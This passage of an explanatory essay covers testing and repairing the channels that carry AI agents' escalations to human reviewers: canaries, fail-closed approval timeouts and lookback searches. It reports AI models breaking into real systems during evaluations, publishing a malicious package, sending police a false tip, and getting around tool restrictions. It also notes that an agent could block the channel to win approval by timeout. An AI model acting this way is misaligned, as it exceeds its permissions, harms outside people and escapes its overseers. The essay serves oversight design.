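If a fault is equally likely to begin at any time between two tests, it goes undetected for half the interval on average. With weekly canaries and one fault a year, the channel would be broken without anyone knowing for about 3.5 days a year, or 1% of the time. If the channel carries 50 escalations a week, about 25 would be sent during those days.

Safety engineers use the same reasoning for equipment that stands idle until an emergency, such as a valve that shuts off gas. IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, calls the periodic checks proof tests. Their purpose is to find faults that the equipment's automatic diagnostics miss, much as canaries find faults that heartbeats miss. A common approximation for the chance that the equipment fails when someone needs it is

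average chance of failure ≈ λ × *T* ÷ 2,

where λ is the number of hidden faults per year and *T* is the time between tests in years. The standard grades safety functions into four levels, and a 1% chance of failure is the boundary between the lowest two.

For a canary, the operator also has to add the deadline, because the alarm sounds only once the deadline has passed.

| Time between canaries | Average wait for the next canary | Time blind at one fault a year | Time blind with a one-day deadline |
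|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 15 days | 4.2% | 4.4% |
| One week | 3.5 days | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| One day | 12 hours | 0.14% | 0.41% |
| One hour | 30 minutes | 0.006% | 0.28% |

With daily canaries, a one-day deadline causes two thirds of the blind time, so the operator would gain more from shortening the deadline than from testing every hour. Reviewers may need the full day to reach a decision, but software can check within minutes whether the case has appeared on their list and raise an alarm if it hasn't.

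Canaries sent at ten every Monday morning don't test the night shift, and reviewers will learn to expect them. Picking a random time within each week solves both problems and lengthens the average wait for the next canary only from 3.5 days to about 4.1.

The calculation assumes that a fault blocks every flag. If it loses only one flag in ten, at random, a weekly canary will take nine and a half weeks on average to reveal it. A fault may also affect only one route. Suppose an operator has twelve combinations of scaffold and monitor and tests a different one each week. Each route then gets a canary every twelve weeks, so a fault on one route goes undetected for six weeks on average.

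Reviewing all twelve canaries every week would take a reviewer 36 minutes at three minutes a case. To save time, software can remove eleven of them as soon as they appear on the reviewers' list and leave one for a person to read. The eleven still test every step up to the list.

Nobody knows the fault rate at the start, so one fault a year is only a guess. Canary results gradually replace that guess with evidence. If 52 weekly canaries all arrive, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the share of escalations lost at about 6%. That limit may be loose for a year of testing, but a channel that has failed completely will lose the next canary.

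### Testing the reviewer

Airports have long used planted cases to test the people who examine X-ray images of bags. In threat image projection, software inserts a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag.

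*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence. The study analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. It also used the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage.

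Screeners who detected more of the planted images also did better in the covert tests. For each standard deviation increase in the share of planted images a screener detected, the odds of finding a real item were about one and a half times as high. This is equivalent to the difference between the average covert-test success rate of 79% and a rate of about 85%. The result supports the idea that planted cases measure skill at finding real items. But screeners detected a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so their results on planted images overstated how well they detected real ones.

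It also took many images to tell one screener from another. Psychologists measure this with reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences in skill rather than luck. The Spearman–Brown formula, which matched the data well, predicts how reliability grows with the length of a test. If a test has reliability *r*, one *k* times as long has reliability *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). In the first half-year, 93 images gave a reliability of 0.7. To reach 0.9, the airport would have needed 357 images, almost four times as many.

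| Reliability | Planted images needed per screener | Time needed at one canary a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, enough for comparing groups | 93 to 189 | 1.8 to 3.6 years |
| 0.8, the minimum for decisions about a person | 159 to 324 | 3.1 to 6.2 years |
| 0.9, preferable for such decisions | 357 to 728 | 6.9 to 14 years |

The last column shows how long one reviewer of AI escalations would take to see that many planted cases. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) likewise recommends combining results until the sample is large enough. AI operators should therefore use canaries to assess the channel and the team, not to rank reviewers or decide on their pay. A reviewer who misses one canary may have been unlucky, and punishing reviewers for single misses would encourage them to escalate everything.

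The number of images needed rose during the study because screeners were detecting more of them. When nearly all screeners detect nearly all the images, their scores no longer separate good screeners from average ones. Buser and colleagues could not determine whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images a year, so some could have stayed in use throughout the study. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images once the average detection rate approaches 90%.

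Some planted images also look wrong. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta et al., 2022) describes weapons that seem to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an angle among neatly packed belongings. Screeners at one international airport considered about a third of the planted images unrealistic. A synthetic transcript can have similar flaws, such as an engineer who writes in perfect paragraphs or a project with no history. Making the test case by editing a real session avoids most of these flaws.

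Planted cases can also measure fatigue. CASRA (2018), a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes in its newsletter a study that used planted images to track screeners' detection during their shifts. When the workload was high, detection began to fall after ten minutes, and the decline accelerated. EU rules limit continuous screening to 20 minutes, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time.

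A reviewer who reads a week's 50 transcripts in one sitting works for far longer than 20 minutes. Reading transcripts is slower and more varied than glancing at bags, so attention may fade at a different rate. An operator could check by recording each canary's position in the sitting and comparing the catch rates for early and late ones.

### Special treatment, scarce attention and forgotten routes

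A canary can reach the reviewer even when real flags are lost, if the pipeline treats the two differently. Similarly, a message sent by hand can set off a dead-letter alarm that real failures would not. Staff who know about a test may also watch the list more closely. An unannounced canary that enters through the log avoids both problems.

The filter is meant to remove familiar false alarms, and a canary about deleted jobs looks like one if it appears every few weeks and never leads to action. If staff tune the filter on past decisions, they may train it to discard the canaries, along with flags about real deletions. Staff therefore have to keep canaries out of the tuning data. They also have to keep them out of the weekly totals, where canaries could hide a drop in real flags.

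If reviewers can recognise canaries, they may read them more carefully than real cases. They may also come to assume that anything serious is a test. Buser and colleagues similarly warn that airport screeners who encounter threats only as planted images may conclude that a bag is safe when the system reports that it has not inserted an image. Airports counter this with covert tests using real objects. The equivalent in an oversight pipeline is the scripted program that deletes dummy jobs, because reviewers who investigate will find that the jobs really are missing.

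Canaries take attention away from real cases, which is noticeable on a small team. Anthropic's summarising tool picks out only the most concerning cases, so one dramatic canary could push a real case off the list. The operator can prevent this by adding one place to the list in any week with a canary. At the 2.9% rate the European airport aimed for, a team that reads 50 cases a week would see about three canaries a fortnight and spend less than ten minutes on them.

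That time may not be entirely wasted, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. One purpose of threat image projection is to make threats appear more often. Similarly, a reviewer who has dismissed 200 harmless flags in a row might read the next one more carefully if they knew some flags were tests. No public study appears to have tested this with AI reviewers.

An operator can test the filter without reviewers by keeping a collection of past incidents and running them through it after every change. If Anthropic had done this with the two mass deletions, it would have known after each update whether the filter still discarded such cases.

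Anthropic later carried out a similar check, perhaps without intending to. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during evaluations. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. The scan had left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and staff came across these in August while assembling files for METR. They contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found all four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

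Finding four out of four is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 40%, by the same calculation as for the five planted transcripts. All four incidents also happened in evaluations that the same partner had built, so they are weak evidence that the search would have found a different kind of break-in.

Canaries would not have revealed the first scan's failure. A canary among the 141,000 transcripts would have tested how well the search worked on them, but not whether other transcripts were missing. Weekly canaries in Anthropic's internal coding traffic could also have all arrived while its models were breaking into outside systems during evaluations, and that pipeline mostly did not cover evaluations. On the contractor platforms, a tester could have logged in as an ordinary contractor, typed one question that the classifiers should have flagged, and found within a day that nothing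 had recorded it. But as The Next Web reports, Anthropic had not thought of those platforms as a source of risk, so it had no reason to plant canaries there.

The same problem arises whenever a pipeline grows. The five-transcript test took place before Anthropic extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use, so each newly covered kind of traffic needs its own canaries.

An operator can choose canary routes from the billing records instead of a diagram of the pipeline, so that testing depends less on which routes staff think of. Each week, someone picks one paid request at random, finds out which team, account and scaffold it came from, and plants the next canary there. A route that carries 5% of the requests will come up about once every 20 weeks, even if staff have forgotten it.

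## What to do when the channel is found broken

When a canary goes missing or a heartbeat stops, agents are still working, and some may be waiting for approval of requests that nobody will see. Earlier escalations may already be lost. The operator has to decide what the agents do until the channel works again, and then search the records for escalations that never reached the reviewers.

### When nobody answers

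Suppose an agent asks for permission to delete cluster jobs, and the request has a one-hour deadline. The paging service has been down since the morning, and the backup reviewers can't be reached either. At the deadline, the software can refuse the request (fail closed) or approve it (fail open).

If a timeout counts as approval, a lost request has the same effect as an approved one. The agent deletes the jobs and the log shows an approval. Reconciliation doesn't catch the loss, because the request has a matching decision. The operator can at least record "timed out" as a separate outcome, without a reviewer's name, but this doesn't stop the agent from deleting the jobs.

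Occasional losses do little harm under this rule. If agents make 200 requests a month, reviewers would refuse 2% of them, and the channel loses 1% at random, an unwanted action is approved about once every two years. An outage is much worse. If the channel is down for four days, the system approves all of the roughly 27 requests from that time, and there is a 42% chance that a reviewer would have refused at least one. An agent that can block the channel can also get any request approved by waiting, whereas it gains nothing from blocking the channel if timeouts count as refusals.

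### Amazon's guidance

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, part of Amazon's advice to agent builders, says that if a reviewer doesn't respond, the workflow can notify a second reviewer, escalate to management or use a safe fallback, "typically blocking the operation". AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* also recommends backup reviewers or "safe defaults", but leaves the developer to work out which default is safe.

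Both guides warn against approval workflows without a timeout, because the agent can stall indefinitely. A developer could follow that advice by automatically approving any request left unanswered for ten minutes, but this would remove the protection that approval is meant to provide. Someone also has to choose what happens when the timeout expires, and Amazon's products leave much of that choice to the developer.

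| Product | What happens if nobody answers |
|---|---|
| Step Functions, which runs a workflow one step at a time | The workflow pauses. If the developer has set a time limit, the workflow can then move to a step of the developer's choice |
| Bedrock Agents, which asks the calling application to confirm an action | The application has to handle the timeout |
| AgentCore Runtime, which can run approvals in the background | The time limits in Step Functions usually apply |

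AgentCore also checks regularly that the agent's program is responding, and ends the session after 15 minutes without a reply. A program that does nothing but wait for a reviewer can't answer these checks, so if the reviewer approves after 20 minutes, the session will no longer exist. The risky action won't have happened, but the agent may have stopped halfway through its task. AWS advises developers to run the wait separately from the code that answers the checks.

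Reviewers without access to the approval system may get the evidence through a temporary link. The link has to work until the final deadline, or a backup reviewer who joins late will have a request to judge but no evidence.

AWS sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. An agent can perform "autonomous" actions freely, "notify" actions immediately as long as the operator is aware of them, and "approve" actions only with permission. If a notification is lost, the action still happens, so the "notify" tier fails open. To limit the damage, an operator could have the software require approval for "notify" actions after three missed heartbeats, until the channel recovers. AWS recommends enforcing the tiers at a gateway that the agent's requests pass through, and making this change there would apply it to every agent at once.

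Standing permissions also keep working during an outage. A reviewer may approve a command once and let the agent repeat it without asking, which is convenient for routine commands. AWS advises developers to limit each permission to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, rather than allow every future operation of a given type.

### Which actions should wait

The right default depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that a reviewer would have refused the action, *D* the cost of the damage if it goes ahead wrongly, and *C* the cost of stopping an action that was fine. Refusing is the cheaper default when

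*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Suppose an agent wants to delete cluster jobs, and the chance that the deletion is wrong, *p*, is 1%. A wrong deletion would lose other teams 200 hours of work, and waiting would lose half an hour. Approving by default then loses two hours on average, and refusing loses about half an hour. Now suppose the agent wants to reformat a draft that someone could restore in five minutes. Even if *p* is 5%, approving loses about 15 seconds on average and refusing loses about 28 minutes.

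The usual refusal rate may underestimate *p* during an outage. If an agent broke the channel, a reviewer would be more likely to refuse that agent's requests made while the channel is down.

| Action | Default at the deadline | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a draft or a separate copy of some code | Continue, and list the change for later review | Staff can restore the old version |
| Deleting other people's jobs | Suspend the jobs, or wait | Suspended jobs can resume |
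| Sending an email, submitting a form or publishing software | Refuse | Nobody can reliably take it back |
| Revoking a leaked password | Go ahead | Waiting leaves an intruder inside, and staff can issue a new password |

The leaked password is a good case for failing open, because delay does damage. An operator should write a short list of such exceptions in advance, since an agent could describe almost any action as an emergency.

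People can easily overestimate how reversible an action is. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, while trying to solve a hacking exercise. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. Removing the package did not undo what had happened on those systems, and a reviewer with an hour to respond might have been too late to prevent it.

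Lists of forbidden actions have gaps too. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder through an online form. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model's task was to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. An action that fits no category should therefore need approval.

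### Stopping an agent halfway

Suppose an agent is moving a customer database to a new server and has copied 60 of 100 tables when its approval request times out. If the software simply shuts the agent down, some programs may use the old tables while others use the new ones. HBase users lost data in a similar way when an error interrupted a table split.

The agent should therefore ask for approval before the first step that is hard to reverse. If a request times out later, the software can let the agent finish or undo the current step, save its state and then stop. Staff can resume the task after the repair. In the meantime, rented machines still run up charges, and other teams may be waiting for the result.

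A refusal may also prompt the agent to look for another way to do the task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude reached data behind a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. An agent that can't delete jobs might free up space by deleting the files those jobs need.

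The software that runs the agent's commands therefore has to enforce the refusal, and it should usually also end the task. The wording of the refusal may matter too. Anthropic advises its testing partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. By the same reasoning, "Do not delete any jobs, and end the task" is a better timeout message than "No approval is available".

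The agent also needs a working way to stop. In one of the break-ins during Anthropic's evaluations, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it could not abort its task.

A company can fail closed by stopping a whole category of work. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, 2026, the day it began reviewing their transcripts and found signs of internet access. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review at the end of August. After Claude's false homicide tip to Philadelphia police and similar cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

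"Reliably" needs to be defined with a number, or people under pressure to resume work will decide when the monitoring is good enough. By the rule of three, if the monitoring catches about 60 varied test cases in a row, the upper limit on its miss rate is 5%. Long pauses also create safety risks. Anthropic uses its cybersecurity evaluations to decide which safeguards a new model needs, so it learns less about its models while those evaluations are switched off.

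### Searching the blind period

After securing the agents, the operator can begin a lookback, a review of stored records to find what people missed while the channel was broken. Replaying a dead-letter queue recovers only the flags it kept, but a lookback can also find actions whose flags were lost or that no monitor flagged.

Anthropic made two such discoveries belatedly in 2026: the break-ins during its evaluations, which it began to uncover in July, and the actions it disclosed in October, including the false police tip. These actions had gone undetected, but no public evidence shows that a monitor flagged any of them and that the flag then failed to reach a person. Anthropic's searches still involved the steps an operator would need after a delivery failure.

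The first step is to stop any automatic deletion of logs, queued messages and backups. The operator must then determine when the blind period began. Suppose a reviewer ruled on a canary on March 2, the canary of March 9 never arrived, and staff repaired the channel on March 11. The search should start from March 2, the last confirmed delivery, because starting from March 9, when the alarm went off, could leave out a week of lost escalations. The blind period ends only when a new canary reaches a reviewer, since a repair can fail.

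A later decision on a real flag can shorten the period, but only if that flag took the same route and the fault blocked every flag on it. If the fault dropped one flag in ten, others would have arrived the whole time, so the operator has to go back to the change that caused the fault, or to the oldest surviving record if nobody can identify the change.

Anthropic had no last confirmed delivery for most of its evaluations, because it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts. In July it dated the earliest break-ins to April, but in August it found a fourth incident from January. The first known break-in had therefore gone undetected for at least six months, about twice as long as Anthropic had thought.

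Next, the operator needs a complete list of sessions from the period. Anthropic relied on AI agents for its first scan of about 141,000 runs so that it could disclose the incidents quickly, but the scan missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident. In September, Anthropic searched more widely and relied less on what staff believed about each set-up. The search covered training environments, sub-agent logs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and it included checking the transcripts themselves for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses.

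The operator can then rerun the monitor on the recovered sessions, ideally with both the version that was running at the time and a newer one. The original version shows roughly which flags the channel lost, and the newer one may also find actions the original would have missed.

Neither version is certain to find everything. Anthropic tested several monitors on the first three incidents:

| Monitor | Result |
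|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three incidents |
| Classifiers for the automatic mode of its coding tool | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New offline monitors that read the model's reasoning | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others |

The offline monitors missed the malicious package because they read Mythos 5's reasoning, which stated that its surroundings were simulated, and so treated the harm as not real. A lookback should therefore include at least one monitor that sees only the agent's actions and their results. The success of the new blocking monitors is encouraging, but Anthropic built them in response to these incidents, so it is weaker evidence that they would catch other kinds of misconduct.

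People should read every transcript the monitors flag, if there are few enough. One person working full-time, at three minutes per transcript, would have needed about 230 years to read the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic had Claude review. Most blind periods contain far fewer. If the nine days in March contain 40,000 sessions and the monitors flag 160, one reviewer can read the flagged transcripts in eight hours at the same pace.

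People can read a random sample of the remaining 39,840 sessions to check whether the monitors missed anything common. If they read 300 and find nothing wrong, up to about 1%, or 400 sessions, could still contain something serious. The operator can learn more from the same 15 hours of reading by sampling riskier sessions. For example, if agents had access to important passwords in 2,000 sessions and a sample of 300 of those is clean, up to about 20 of the 2,000 could still contain something serious.

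### Warning others and stating what is unknown

Staff should first read the sessions where someone can still prevent or undo damage, such as those where the agent is still running or a backup is about to expire. People outside the company may need a warning before the search is complete. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on July 24 and notified the affected organisations on July 27. The two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

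Philadelphia police waited longer to be told. Anthropic discovered the false tip on September 28, 72 days after the model submitted it, and told the department nine days later, on October 7. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A fixed deadline for warning outsiders could have shortened those nine days, but not the 72 before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip.

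The results should include what the search could no longer establish. If a session was never logged, rerunning the monitor can't find it. If an escalation arrived nine days late, nobody can be sure what a reviewer would have decided on the first day. The operator may also never learn what outsiders did with leaked data.

The report should also state what the search was looking for. In September, Anthropic said its wider search had found no other cases as severe as the four break-ins. Less than three weeks later, it discovered the police tip. This doesn't contradict the September statement, because Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe, and a search for break-ins could easily miss an ordinary web form. But a reader who took the statement to mean that no other unwanted actions had occurred would have been wrong.

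Explanations of why an agent acted can wait until the affected organisations have been warned. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. By September, it thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion, and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had written. It said it made this mistake partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The quick warning was useful to the affected organisations, and would have been just as useful without a claim about what Claude believed.

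### Records to keep

Anthropic could find three incidents within a day of starting because it generally stores the full records of its benchmark evaluations. Those records included the models' written reasoning, so investigators could later rerun a model from a chosen point, change the evidence it saw and compare what it did. Anthropic's first search went wrong because it lacked an equally reliable record of which test environments could reach the internet.

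The police had their own record of the false tip. After Anthropic notified them, they found the submission in their website's tip records and confirmed that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Officials did not explain why. A real witness's tip might also have reached nobody if the site had marked it as spam.

Companies also have to keep records long enough. With a 90-day limit, Anthropic would have had no transcript of the January break-in by August, and would have discovered the false tip only 18 days before its transcript was deleted. Keeping every transcript for a year is expensive and creates a store of sensitive data. It is cheaper to keep full records only for sessions with internet access or powerful permissions, and shorter summaries of the rest, but a summary may leave out details that a later monitor needs.

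For approvals, AWS recommends recording the reviewer's identity, the times of the notification and the response, the action, the decision and any escalation to someone else. Operators can then easily find requests that have a notification time but no response time. AWS also advises developers to store the evidence before sending the notification, so that the case is preserved if the message is lost. Step Functions sends its history to Amazon's log service only if the developer has enabled logging for that workflow, so the operator should check that setting before agents start asking for approval.
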